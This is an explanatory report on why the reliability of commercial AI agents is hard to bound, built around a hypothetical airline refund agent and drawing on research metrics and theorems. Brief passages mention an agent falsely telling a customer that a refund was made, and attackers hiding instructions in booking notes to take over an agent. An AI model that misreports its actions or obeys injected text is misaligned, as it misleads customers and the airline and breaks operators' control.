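# Autonomous AI agents in commercial use: why their performance is hard to bound across changing circumstances

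## What is a commercial AI agent, and what would it mean to bound its performance?

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a multi-step task by choosing and taking actions through software tools. Unlike a chatbot that only explains an airline's refund rules, an agent can pay the refund. Companies use agents to deal with customers, write software and draft credit assessments, and some already do so on a large scale. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) cites the bank BNY, which reports that 20,000 of its employees are building agents on an internal platform, and the payments company Stripe, which each week merges more than 1,300 code changes written by agents and reviewed by people.

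Bounding an agent's performance means giving a justified limit on how often it fails, how badly it can fail, or what it can do at all. A company will want such a limit before it lets an agent handle refunds, and so will anyone who insures or supervises the company. These limits are hard to establish, partly because of how agents work.

Researchers and companies do not agree on a definition of "AI agent". Lassiter and Bent (2026) compare two leading companies' definitions in *Defining AI Agents*. OpenAI calls agents "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic describes systems in which language models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". A program that runs through a fixed list of steps might meet OpenAI's definition, but Anthropic's excludes it because the model has to choose the steps. That choice is the feature that matters for bounding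 an agent's performance, since nobody has written down the sequence of steps in advance.

### How one request passes through an agent

A hypothetical airline uses an AI agent to handle 500 customer-service requests a day. The agent has three tools, which let it look up a booking, change it, and refund up to $200 per request. A written policy sets out who is owed what.

The model only produces text. The scaffold, the software around the model, turns some of that text into action. Lassiter and Bent describe a tool as a function that the agent can call, and a tool call as a response that triggers a tool.

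Suppose a customer writes that the airline cancelled her Friday flight and that she wants her money back. The scaffold combines her message with the policy and a description of the three tools, and sends the text to the model. The model responds with a tool call, a short structured text that names the look-up tool and gives her booking reference. The scaffold runs the look-up and appends the result, which shows one passenger, a $140 fare and a cancelled flight. It sends this longer text to the model, which produces its next call, a refund of $140. The scaffold passes the call to the payment system, appends the confirmation and runs the model once more. The model then writes a reply to the customer, and the loop ends.

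In *Building effective agents*, Willison quotes Anthropic's account of this loop. Anthropic stresses that the agent needs "ground truth" from its environment at each step, such as the result of a tool call, to assess its progress. The agent may also pause to ask a person. Developers commonly add a stopping condition, such as a maximum number of rounds.

The model can make a mistake in any round. It may look up the wrong booking, treat the fare for one leg as the fare for the whole trip, or tell the customer that her refund is on its way when it never made the refund call. An ordinary refund program can make mistakes too, but its programmers wrote each branch, and a tester can check them one at a time. The airline's agent accepts whatever customers write, and the steps it takes depend on their wording as well as on the booking.

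### Why the deployment is the thing to assure

Even if the model's supplier has tested it thoroughly, the airline still writes the policy text, chooses the tools, sets the refund limit and connects the booking database, and each of these choices affects what happens to a customer. Hsu and colleagues therefore attach any claim of reliability to the deployment, meaning one agent as a given organisation runs it. They would identify a deployment by its model and version, scaffold (which they call the harness), tools, credentials, operating environment, accountable owner, and the time at which this configuration was in force.

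They give the example of a product that poses one risk in a sealed-off test environment with read-only permission and a different risk with credentials for live systems. Similarly, without its refund and change tools, the airline's agent could still mislead a customer but could not pay out any money. If the airline raised the refund limit from $200 to $2,000, the largest possible mistaken refund would grow tenfold, even though the model had not changed.

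Hsu and colleagues would accept the supplier's tests as evidence, and they think shared catalogues of assessed capabilities could reduce the work. They would still require a separate claim for each deployed combination, because the setting and the way the capabilities work together can change how the agent fails. Experimenters face a similar problem. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran each of their two benchmarks with a single scaffold, and they caution that other scaffolds could give qualitatively different results.

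A deployment also changes over time as the supplier updates the model, the IT department adds a tool, or someone gives a credential broader access. Hsu and colleagues warn that such changes can lead an agent to exceed its limits without anyone at the institution deciding that it should.

### Four things that a bound can limit

"Bounded performance" can mean at least four things, and people who use the phrase often leave open which one they have in mind.

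| What the bound limits | What the airline could say |
|---|---|
| Average failure | Over a month, the agent mishandles at most 1% of requests |
| The chance of failure at the next request | Whoever writes next, the agent has at most a 1% chance of mishandling that request |
| The harm of the worst failure | The agent cannot lose more than $200 in refunds on any one request |
| The set of possible actions | The agent can look up, change and refund bookings, and do nothing else |

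An agent's average error rate can be low even when its error rate for some customers is high. Suppose 475 of the day's 500 requests are simple and the agent mishandles 0.4% of those, while the other 25 concern group bookings, of which it mishandles 12%. The expected number of mistakes is 1.9 + 3 = 4.9 a day, or 0.98% of all requests. The airline could therefore promise an average below 1%, even though customers with group bookings would face a 12% chance of a wrong result.

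In that case the airline could at least send group bookings to its staff. This works only if the agent's failures are concentrated in kinds of task the airline can recognise. Rabanser and colleagues imagine an airline agent that receives the same refund request five times under identical conditions, approves it three times and denies it twice. An agent that always succeeds on the same 60% of tasks has the same average success rate as one with a 60% chance of success on every task. The company can learn which tasks the first agent fails, but it can't tell which tasks to keep from the second, because any of them may fail on any day.

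A low chance of failure on every request does not limit the damage a failure can do, and a score that combines frequency with severity can hide how severe the failures are. Rabanser and colleagues compute a safety score by multiplying the share of tasks on which an agent breaks a rule by the average severity of those breaches, then subtracting the product from 1. They weight low severity at 0.25, medium at 0.5 and high at 1. An agent that commits only low-severity breaches, on 4% of tasks, scores 0.99 (1 − 0.04 × 0.25), the same as an agent that commits only high-severity breaches, on 1% of tasks (1 − 0.01 × 1). Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability average because averages hide rare catastrophes, but their safety score can hide them too, so a buyer would want to see frequency and severity separately.

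The $200 cap, by contrast, holds however bad the agent is. Even if it wrongly refunded the full $200 on every request, the airline would lose no more than 500 × $200 = $100,000 a day. But the cap covers only refunds, and any limit on harm covers only the kinds of harm that somebody thought to include. A mistaken change to a booking can strand a family overnight, and the hotel rooms, new seats and compensation may cost far more than $200.

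The list of an agent's possible actions is an even weaker guarantee of good work. An agent with no tool for deleting customer accounts will not delete any, but it may still get every refund wrong. Hsu and colleagues make this distinction for the internal platforms on which bank staff build their own agents. They propose that a platform should come with a claim about the most that any agent on it can do, and they are explicit that this claim covers containment, not the quality of any agent's work.

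Software can enforce a refund cap or a list of permitted actions, and these limits hold in all circumstances as long as the software works and nobody finds a way around it. A failure rate has to come from observing the agent, and it applies to conditions like those observed, so any statement of a failure rate needs to describe those conditions.

### Capability, reliability and the conditions of use

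An agent's capability is how often it succeeds on average, while its reliability is how consistently, robustly, predictably and safely it behaves. Rabanser and colleagues identified these four qualities by surveying practice in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Consistency is whether an agent gives the same result on the same task, robustness is whether it copes when conditions change, predictability is whether it can recognise when it is likely to fail, and safety is how severe its failures are.

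Rabanser and colleagues accept that an agent that is always right needs no separate measure of reliability. They argue that other agents do, because two agents with the same average performance can differ greatly in how they fail, and present models are well short of perfect on realistic tasks. Hsu and colleagues use "reliability" somewhat differently, to mean performance and containment under stated conditions over a stated interval, so a claim about an agent's reliability also covers the controls around it.

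An operational profile is the share of each kind of request that a system receives in use. The airline's profile above was 95% simple requests and 5% group bookings. If a storm closes an airport on the day of several school trips, half of the 500 requests might concern groups. The same agent, with the same failure rate on each kind of request, would then make 1 + 30 = 31 mistakes, or 6.2%, instead of about five.

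The storm is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the conditions an agent was tested in and those it is used in. Shifts can also come from inside the company. Rabanser and colleagues describe a flight database that, after an update, returns its fields in a new order and writes dates as "Jan 15, 2025" instead of "2025-01-15". The information is the same, but an agent that relied on the old format may now misread it.

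An operational design domain is the stated set of conditions in which a system is meant to work. Hsu and colleagues borrow the term from automated driving and propose that, for financial agents, it specify the use case, the data, the customers, the jurisdiction and the cost of failure, among other things. Proposals to certify agents for stated conditions rest on this idea. The airline might declare that its agent serves individual passengers and groups, in English, on the airline's own flights. If a customer asks about another carrier's flight, the agent should then stop, refuse or pass the request on. The failure rate can still change inside the domain, as it did on the day of the storm, when every request was of a kind the airline had declared. To limit the average failure rate, the airline needs to know the mix of requests as well as which kinds the domain includes.

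### Assisting a person and acting alone

An agent needs a stronger bound on its performance when nobody checks its output before it takes effect. A person reviews a coding assistant's proposed change before it goes into use, whereas the output of an unattended customer-service agent is the final action. Rabanser and colleagues credit human review for the wide adoption of coding assistants despite their imperfect reliability. They argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when it works on its own.

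Suppose the airline's agent handles 500 requests a day and makes a mistake on 2% of them, or ten a day. If a clerk approves every action and catches nine mistakes in ten, one a day reaches customers. Without the clerk, the agent would have to cut its own failure rate to 0.2% to give customers the same service. Nine in ten is a generous assumption for someone who approves 500 actions a day. The clerk may also notice a pattern. If the agent has misread a clause of the policy, a person who sees the same wrong refund for the third time can stop it, whereas an unattended agent may keep paying it until somebody checks the accounts.

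The stakes depend on whether an action can be undone, as well as on whether the agent works alone. Hsu and colleagues sort actions into twelve classes, largely by reversibility, and count a draft written for a person as fully reversible but not a payment. Judging by the action alone, they rate an agent that reads records unsupervised as lower risk than an assistant that drafts a wire transfer for one-click approval. An agent's performance needs the strictest bounds when it acts alone and its actions can't be undone. Some of the airline's refunds come close to meeting both conditions.

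By late 2026 agents can carry out long, difficult tasks. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the new model took 30 hours to put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into computer-checkable form. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) calculates that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human labour. People still assist with much of this work. Over the preceding six months, they stepped in at least once on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully.

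Agents do less well on ordinary office work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work, and none met the group's standard for an employee. Success also varies widely with the kind of task. In November OpenAI reported that its agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided. They succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed on 75% of complex tasks in inference coding, which is work on the software that runs finished models (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). A company's overall success rate therefore depends heavily on which of these tasks it gives to agents.

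## Why does a good test result not carry over to new circumstances?

An agent's failure rate next month can differ widely from its failure rate in a test, even if the tester made no mistake. The simplest reason is that the mix of requests changes.

In a harder version of the airline storm example, suppose the agent fails on 1% of routine requests and 20% of disrupted group bookings, such as a school party whose flight the airline has cancelled. On an ordinary day, 95% of requests are routine and 5% are from disrupted groups, so the overall failure rate is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 20% = 1.95%, or about ten failures in 500 requests. The storm changes the mix to 60% routine requests and 40% disrupted groups. The failure rate rises to 0.60 × 1% + 0.40 × 20% = 8.6%, or 43 failures in 500 requests, although the agent has not changed.

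The airline can partly prepare for this. If it knows both failure rates, it can work out the overall rate for any mix. But the 20% rate for disrupted group bookings is itself an average, not an upper limit. The agent might fail on 10% of groups with a single booking reference and 60% of groups with several. If four groups in five have a single reference, the average is 20% (0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 60%). If the next storm mostly strands groups with several references, the failure rate can go well above 20%.

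Real agents' success rates vary at least as much between kinds of task. OpenAI's November report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, gives success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing code that serves models. Both rates come from the same period, 1 August to 18 October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). If a team gave its agents only these two kinds of work, 80% monitoring and 20% coding, they would succeed on 68% of tasks. With the proportions reversed, they would succeed on 36%.

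A changing mix of tasks also makes trends hard to interpret. EconoTimes reports that the agents' success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that take a human two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight hours. OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed what they assigned to agents. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out that stronger models and better choices about what to delegate could both explain the rise. Another company that gave the same agents whatever work came up might see a success rate below 46%.

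A score can also be too high because the developer fitted the system to the examples. According to Radar Digital's *AI agents fail unseen tests, AgentSWE reveals* (2026), systems that scored above 90 on the supplied examples in AgentSWE, a study of programming agents, averaged 9.9 on unseen tests. The study covered 25 tasks, and 20 of the 50 attempts to create an agent scored zero. Some systems failed to run properly, and others had solutions that suited only the examples.

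### What changes after the test

At least seven things can change under a deployed agent.

| What changes | Example at the airline |
|---|---|
| The mix of requests | A storm raises the share of disrupted group bookings from 5% to 40% |
| The wording of instructions | A manager replaces "refund the fare" in the policy with "put things right for the customer" |
| Tools and data formats | The booking system starts to give amounts in cents instead of dollars |
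| The model version | The supplier replaces the model with a newer one |
| The outside world | A new law entitles passengers to a refund after a three-hour delay |
| Other parties who adapt to the agent | Customers discover that a mention of a funeral usually brings a refund |
| The state that the agent's own actions have created | The agent has moved 60 passengers to the evening flight, which is now full |

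Even if each of these seven conditions had only two forms, there would be 128 combinations, and a test under one set of conditions covers only one of them.

*Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (Vinay, 2025) draws on published work to list fifteen ways that systems built on language models fail. Several of them begin outside the model. A correct tool call can still fail because the tool's data format has changed or the system has reached a usage limit. The error then passes to later steps, and engineers may mistake it for a fault in the model's reasoning. Vinay made no new measurements, so the list does not show how often these failures occur.

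The airline's change from dollars to cents might not cause any visible error. A card fee of $1.80 now arrives as 180. If the agent reads this as dollars, it refunds $180, which is within the $200 limit.

A new model version may do better on average but worse on some requests that the old version handled well. Vinay cites evidence that changing a model's version, or the settings it runs under, can disrupt behaviour that had been stable. A company can also make such changes itself to save money, for instance by having its scaffold shorten long texts or switch to a cheaper model when traffic is heavy. Vinay warns that answers can then get worse without triggering an alert, and that users will often notice first.

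Customers who adapt to the agent can do more damage than a chance event such as a storm, because they look for its mistakes. Suppose the agent wrongly pays whenever a customer mentions a funeral, and one in 2,000 test requests mentions one. This adds 0.05 percentage points to the failure rate in the test. If somebody describes the trick on a travel forum and 5% of customers try it, it adds 5 points. The test measured how often customers came across the weakness by accident, which doesn't predict how often they will use it on purpose. An attacker can also take control of the agent by hiding instructions in text it reads, such as the notes on a booking.

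The agent's actions change the conditions it faces later. Testers usually reset the booking database before each task, but it isn't reset during commercial use. After an afternoon of moving passengers to the evening flight, the agent has to deal with a full flight, a waiting list and records it wrote itself. If it entered a wrong departure time at noon, it may rely on that time for every later request about the flight. One mistake can then cause many more, which a test of separate tasks would not reveal.

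### Cases that the instructions leave open

The airline's agent will attempt almost anything a customer asks for, including things that the author of its instructions never imagined.

The airline's policy requires the agent to refund the fare if the airline cancels the flight. On the day of the storm, a teacher who paid for 30 pupils with one card writes in. The airline has cancelled only the outward flight and has offered a coach that would get the group there four hours late. The policy's wording is compatible with either answer to each of three questions: whether a coach counts as a replacement, whether the agent should refund half the fare or all of it, and whether the $200 limit applies to the whole request or to each pupil.

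Vinay writes that models tend to adopt one interpretation of an ambiguous instruction without asking for clarification. The result looks logical, so engineers often blame the model's reasoning when the fault lies in the instruction. An agent can also follow its instructions correctly and still break an unwritten business rule. For example, the airline's finance department may insist that refunds go only to the card used for payment.

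A longer policy would settle the teacher's case but leave others open, and the added rules may conflict. New employees also get incomplete instructions, but they cope because they know roughly what an airline wants and ask when they are unsure. Language models have picked up much of this background knowledge from text and often guess sensibly, but that doesn't let the airline put a limit on how often they will guess wrong.

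Open cases are also a problem for testers. Testers need to know the right answer to mark a response right or wrong, so they will tend to choose cases that the policy settles. The airline cannot state a failure rate for requests like the teacher's until a manager decides what she should get, and two managers might decide differently.

### A formula for error under shift

Statistical learning theory has a classic result about how much worse a system can do when conditions change. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, considered a classifier for which there are plenty of labelled examples from one setting, but few or none from the setting in which people will use it. *Self-training through Classifier Disagreement for Cross-Domain Opinion Target Extraction* (2023) states their bound in this form:

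error in use ≤ test error + ½ × distance between the two settings + best joint error

The bound applies to a rule that gives one of two answers, such as "refund due" or "no refund due". The airline's agent does much more than that, so the formula covers at most one of its decisions, but the difficulty is clear even in that one.

Test error is the rule's error rate under the test conditions, and the airline can estimate it by testing.

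The distance compares the requests that arrive in the two settings. The requests on which any two rules of the kind under study disagree make up some share of the total in the test and some share in use. The distance is twice the largest difference between these shares for any pair of rules. In the storm example, two rules might agree on every routine request and disagree on every disrupted group. The share on which they disagree rises from 5% to 40%, a difference of 35 percentage points. If only the mix changes, no pair of rules can produce a larger difference, so half the distance is 35 points.

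Suppose the failures in the example are all wrong decisions about whether a refund is due. The formula's upper limit on the error during the storm is then 1.95% + 35% + the best joint error, which is at least 36.95%. The actual rate was 8.6%. The limit is so loose because it has to hold even for a rule that gets every extra group booking wrong.

The best joint error is the lowest total that any single rule of this kind could achieve when its error rates in the test and in use are added together. It is large when the right answers change between the two settings. Suppose late cancellations make up 10% of requests both in the test and during the storm. The airline normally refuses to refund them but makes an exception for the storm, and the text that the agent receives does not mention the exception. Whatever a rule does with these requests, it will be wrong in one setting or the other, so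 the joint error is at least 10%. *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) explains that if the joint error is too large, a classifier trained in the old setting can never be approximately correct in the new one.

Estimating the distance requires a sample of requests from both settings. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) describes the procedure, which amounts to training a classifier to guess which setting each request came from. The more accurately it guesses, the greater the distance. Estimating the joint error also requires the correct answers to the requests. The airline has neither the requests nor the answers for a storm that has not happened yet. After the storm it could estimate both quantities, but by then it could count the agent's failures directly.

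The airline could use last winter's storm as a substitute, assuming the next one will be similar, but it would still need a great deal of data. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* gives an allowance for sampling error that depends on the VC dimension of the set of rules, which is the largest number of examples that the rules can sort into two groups in every possible way. With a VC dimension of 1,000 and a million requests from each setting, the allowance adds about 34 percentage points to the bound at 95% confidence. At 500 requests a day, the airline would take more than five years to collect a million. A language model with billions of adjustable numbers presumably has a VC dimension far above 1,000, which would make the allowance even larger.

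### What an agent would have to know to cope with any shift

Instead of measuring each shift, a company might hope for an agent that copes with all of them. Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that such an agent must have learned a good deal about how its environment works.

Their theorem uses regret, which is the gap between the best average result any agent could achieve in given conditions and the result this agent achieves. If the best possible handling of a stormy day would save the airline $10,000 and its agent saves $9,200, the agent's regret is $800. An agent with low regret can still fail often, because even the best agent will leave some families stranded when every flight is full.

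Richens and Everitt show that any agent whose regret stays below a fixed limit under a sufficiently large set of shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. A causal model represents which things affect which others and how strongly, so it can be used to predict the effect of changing one of them. Lower regret requires a more accurate model, and an agent with no regret must have an exact one in almost all environments. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an accurate enough causal model is enough to work out decisions with low regret.

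An agent that has learned only correlations can fail when circumstances change, because the change can break them. At the airline, long queues at the service desk might coincide with cancelled flights. An agent could use the queues to predict cancellations and do well for years. If the airport then opens ten more desks, the queues disappear but the cancellations continue. To cope with this change, the agent must have learned that cancellations cause queues and not the other way round.

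The proof recovers the causal model from the agent's choices. Suppose the agent must either pay a refund at once, which is worth 0 points to the airline, or ask the customer to wait for the evening flight. Waiting is worth 100 points if the flight leaves and −200 if it does not. In clear weather the flight always leaves, and the agent knows only the probability of a storm. Suppose also that it chooses to wait whenever that probability is below 50% and to refund whenever it is above. If the agent always makes the best choice, both options must be worth the same at 50%. That is true only if the flight leaves in one storm out of three, since 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (⅓ × 100 − ⅔ × 200) = 0. An observer can therefore work out how storms affect departures from the probability at which the agent switches. Richens and Everitt prove that an observer who asks enough questions of this sort can recover the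 whole causal model.

If the agent's regret can be as high as 10 points, it might switch at any storm probability between 45% and 55%. The observer would then infer that between 26% and 39% of evening flights leave during a storm, so an agent with some regret yields only an approximate model.

The theorem depends on several assumptions. The agent must cope with changes to every relevant variable in its environment, including changes that occur only with some probability. The best decision must depend on the conditions, since otherwise an agent could succeed without knowing anything about them. Richens and Everitt leave out some kinds of shift, such as the appearance of new variables. They also assume the agent knows which shift has happened. This makes its task easier, so an agent that had to find out for itself would need at least as much knowledge.

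For commercial agents, the most important restriction on Richens and Everitt's result is that the agent's decision must not affect its environment. A system that labels images meets this condition, but the airline's agent does not, because it fills a seat every time it moves a passenger. Richens and Everitt expect that the result can be extended to such cases, because the assumption mainly simplifies the proofs.

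Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a related theorem for agents whose actions do change their environment. Their agent pursues goals made up of as many as n sub-goals, such as finding a booking, moving all 30 pupils and then confirming the change. It may fail, but its chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. Let P be the probability that a particular action in a particular situation leads to a particular next situation. Richens and colleagues prove that an observer can work out P from the agent's choices with an error of at most

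√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If P is 50% and δ is 10%, the error is at most 24 percentage points for goals with up to 11 sub-goals, and at most 7.5 points for goals with up to 101. An agent that can pursue goals with many sub-goals must therefore have learned a lot about its environment. But an agent that optimizes only for the immediate result of each action can perform perfectly without having learned any of these probabilities.

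The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. If P is 0.1%, with 101 sub-goals and the same δ, the error can be as large as 0.47 percentage points, almost five times P. The agent can therefore meet the required standard while containing almost no information about an event that happens once in a thousand requests. At 500 requests a day, the airline would see such an event every two days on average.

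The 2025 theorem covers new goals in an environment whose workings stay the same. It assumes that the agent can observe everything relevant and can get from any situation to any other. Airlines do not meet these conditions, because a flight that has left cannot return to the gate, and a new law or booking system changes what an action leads to. Richens and colleagues point out that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals.

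Both theorems assume an agent that performs well under very demanding conditions and derive what it must have learned. They don't show that present agents have low regret across many shifts or have learned accurate causal models. An agent that passes the airline's test has coped with the conditions in that test, which are a tiny part of what the 2024 theorem requires. Its training data may also lack the information needed to learn an accurate causal model. Richens and Everitt note that observations generally can't establish what causes what without experiments or further assumptions.

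Evidence that an agent has learned how its environment works would not bound its failures either. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a simulated environment with 20 states and five actions. They recovered the environment's probabilities from the agents' choices with low average error, yet every agent they tested failed completely on some goals.

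## How much does an agent's behaviour vary on the same task?

An agent can mishandle a request it handled correctly an hour earlier, even if the wording, tools and booking are the same. A tester who tries each request only once cannot see this variation. The airline could test exactly the requests it will receive next month and still not know how the agent will handle any one of them.

Some of the variation is deliberate. A language model generates text one piece at a time, and a setting called temperature controls how random each choice is. At a temperature of zero, the model always chooses the piece it rates most likely, yet the output of hosted models still varies. Rabanser and colleagues attribute this to rounding and server load, among other causes. Computers round when they add decimals, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and the order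 can depend on how many other requests the server is processing. A tiny difference in the total can change which piece the model chooses, which may change which tool an agent calls.

Overall scores hardly show how much an agent's behaviour varies on the same task. In *MemCode* (2026), a system built on GPT-4o-mini answered the same 1,540 questions six times at a temperature of zero, and its scores differed by at most 0.84 percentage points. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), which tests agents that work with images, reports standard deviations of 1.21 points for GPT-5.4 and 0.70 points for Kimi 2.6 over three full repeats.

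Results on individual tasks can vary much more. In *ORAgentBench* (2026), an agent that combined the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro with the scaffold Claude Code attempted 107 planning and optimisation problems three times each. It solved 14 of them every time and another 33 only once or twice. The overall success rate was far steadier. The rate on easy problems varied most, with a standard deviation of 6.5 points.

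### Two agents that succeed nine times in ten

Suppose the airline compares two agents, and both succeed on 90% of its test requests. Agent A always solves the same 90% of requests and always fails on the rest. Agent B has a 90% chance of success on any request.

The measure pass^k is the chance that an agent succeeds on all k attempts at the same task. Suppose agent A always succeeds on 90% of requests and always fails on the rest, while agent B has a 90% chance of success on each attempt at any request. Agent A's pass^8 is then 0.90, and agent B's is 0.9⁸, or about 0.43. Developers often report a different measure, pass@k, which is the chance of at least one success in k attempts. It makes agent B look almost perfect, because B will nearly always succeed at least once in eight attempts.

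Outcome consistency measures the same difference on a scale from 0 to 1. If p̂ is the share of attempts at a task that succeed, the task scores (2p̂ − 1)², and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. A task that always ends the same way scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. Agent A therefore scores 1 and agent B scores (2 × 0.9 − 1)² = 0.64. With few attempts per task, luck raises these scores a little, because some variable tasks will happen to end the same way each time. With five attempts per task, agent B would score 0.71 on average, and an agent with a 50% chance of success on every attempt would average 0.20 instead of 0.

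Customers can exploit agent B's variation by asking again. Suppose someone who is owed nothing makes the same claim eight times, and B wrongly pays on one attempt in ten. The chance of at least one wrong refund is then 57%.

### How the Princeton study tested 15 models

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton measured outcome consistency and eleven other quantities for 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, dating from March 2024 to May 2026.

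Rabanser and colleagues used two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions, each with a single correct answer, that require web browsing, working with files and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench is close to the airline example. A language model plays a customer, and the agent has to follow a policy while it changes bookings and pays refunds in a simulated database. The agent succeeds only if the database ends up exactly as it should. They used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24.

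They grouped their measures under consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. The table gives the most important ones. A₀ is the agent's success rate under ordinary conditions.

| Measure | Procedure | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome consistency | Run each task five times | Average of (2p̂ − 1)² |
| Fault robustness | Make tool calls fail at random | Success rate with faults ÷ A₀, at most 1 |
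| Environment robustness | Change field names and the formats of dates and times | Success rate with changes ÷ A₀, at most 1 |
| Prompt robustness | Reword each task in five ways | Success rate when reworded ÷ A₀, at most 1 |
| Calibration | Ask the agent afterwards how confident it is, from 0 to 100 | 1 − Σ (n_b ÷ N) × gap_b |
| Discrimination | Use the same confidence ratings | Share of success–failure pairs in which the success has the higher rating |
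| Safety | Have GPT-4o look for broken rules in the transcript | 1 − (1 − S_comp) × (1 − S_harm) |

If the airline's agent succeeds on 80% of requests as the tester wrote them and on 60% when the same requests are reworded, its prompt robustness is 0.60 ÷ 0.80 = 0.75.

To calculate calibration, the tester sorts the N tasks into bands by the agent's confidence. Each band holds n_b tasks, and gap_b is the difference between the agent's average confidence in that band and its actual success rate. Suppose the agent reports 90% confidence on 100 requests and gets 70 right, then reports 60% on another 100 and gets 60 right. The gaps are 0.20 and 0, and each band holds half the tasks, so the agent's calibration is 1 − (0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0) = 0.90.

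Good calibration doesn't guarantee good discrimination. An agent that reports 80% confidence on every request and succeeds on 80% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't help decide which requests to pass to a person. According to Princeton's *Methodology* page, a tie counts as half a correct pair, so the agent's discrimination is 0.5, the same as guessing.

The safety formula is the score described earlier. S_comp is the share of tasks without a breach, and S_harm is 1 minus the average severity of the breaches.

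Rabanser and colleagues also calculate an overall reliability score, the average of consistency, predictability and robustness. Consistency includes how similar the agent's actions and costs are from run to run. Predictability is the Brier score, calculated as 1 minus the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

### Accuracy rose faster than reliability

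The Princeton group publishes its scores separately for each model. Three of its pages cover the 26 airline tasks: *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

| Measure | Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Overall reliability | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
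| Outcome consistency | 0.761 | 0.795 | 0.829 |
| Fault robustness | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Prompt robustness | 1.000 | 0.872 | 1.000 |
| Calibration | 0.329 | 0.728 | 0.890 |
| Discrimination | 0.411 | 0.567 | 0.720 |
| Safety | 0.551 | 0.968 | 0.962 |

Accuracy almost quadrupled between the oldest and newest of these models, while overall reliability rose from 0.70 to 0.89. The gap is wider on GAIA, where Princeton's *Benchmark* page lists agents with accuracies from 12.9% to 79.2% but reliability scores from only 0.69 to 0.85. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than the models they replaced. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists its reliability as 0.79 on GAIA and 0.89 on the airline tasks.

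Part of the gap comes from how consistency is scored. An agent that fails every time is perfectly consistent, so a weak model can start with a high score and have little room to improve. The least accurate agent on GAIA, at 12.9%, ties for the highest outcome consistency, 0.84. Reliability measured this way can hardly rise as fast as accuracy, even if agents become much more dependable in the everyday sense.

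The airline results cover only 26 tasks, so one can work out roughly what happened on them. GPT-5.5's accuracy and outcome consistency fit 62 successes in 78 runs, which is three runs of each task, although the paper describes five. They imply that 21 tasks ended the same way every time and five had mixed results. By the same arithmetic, six tasks had mixed results for GPT-5.2 and seven for Claude 3 Haiku. The rise in outcome consistency over two years therefore amounts to two tasks, too few to establish a trend.

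The same figures suggest where GPT-5.5 lies between agents A and B. It must have solved 18 or 19 of the tasks on all three runs, whereas an agent with a 79.5% chance of success on every task would solve only about 13 that consistently. But between 7 and 10 of GPT-5.5's 16 failures were on tasks that it solved on another run. An airline could learn which two or three tasks GPT-5.5 always fails and give them to its staff, but this would prevent only about half of the failures.

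### Where the runs diverge

Agents tend to choose similar actions each time but take them in a different order. On GAIA, similarity scores range from 0.71 to 0.90 for the mix of actions and from 0.53 to 0.79 for their order. The amount of computation also varies widely, which makes costs hard to predict. Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones, and suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a task.

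An agent can take its steps in a different order without harm if the result is right. To find out which variations matter, Yagubyan (*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, 2026) ran six models ten times on each of 19 office tasks. The simulated tools always returned the same output for the same input, so all the variation came from the models. Across pairs of runs, the average similarity was 0.87 for the sequence of tools and 0.69 for the inputs the agent gave them.

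When an agent used much the same tools in the same order each time, it was right on 90.2% of runs. When the sequence varied more, it was right on 61.2%. Variation in the details it gave the tools did not predict failure. But the link between sequence and success is partly a result of the scoring, because Yagubyan counted a run as correct only if the agent had called every required tool. He also counted "Alice" and "alice" as different details, which makes harmless variation look large. Other variation in the details can be harmful. At the airline, two runs might call the look-up and refund tools in the same order but refund $140 in one and $70 in the other.

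Vague instructions had a larger effect than the choice of model. On deliberately ambiguous tasks, such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow", the similarity of the details fell to 0.52, against 0.72 on the other tasks. So in cases like the teacher with 30 pupils, where the policy leaves the answer open, the airline should expect answers to differ from day to day, as well as doubtful ones. Yagubyan also found that 60% of first divergences happened in the first two steps. An early difference can affect every later step, which is how errors build up over long tasks.

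### Rewording, faults and new formats

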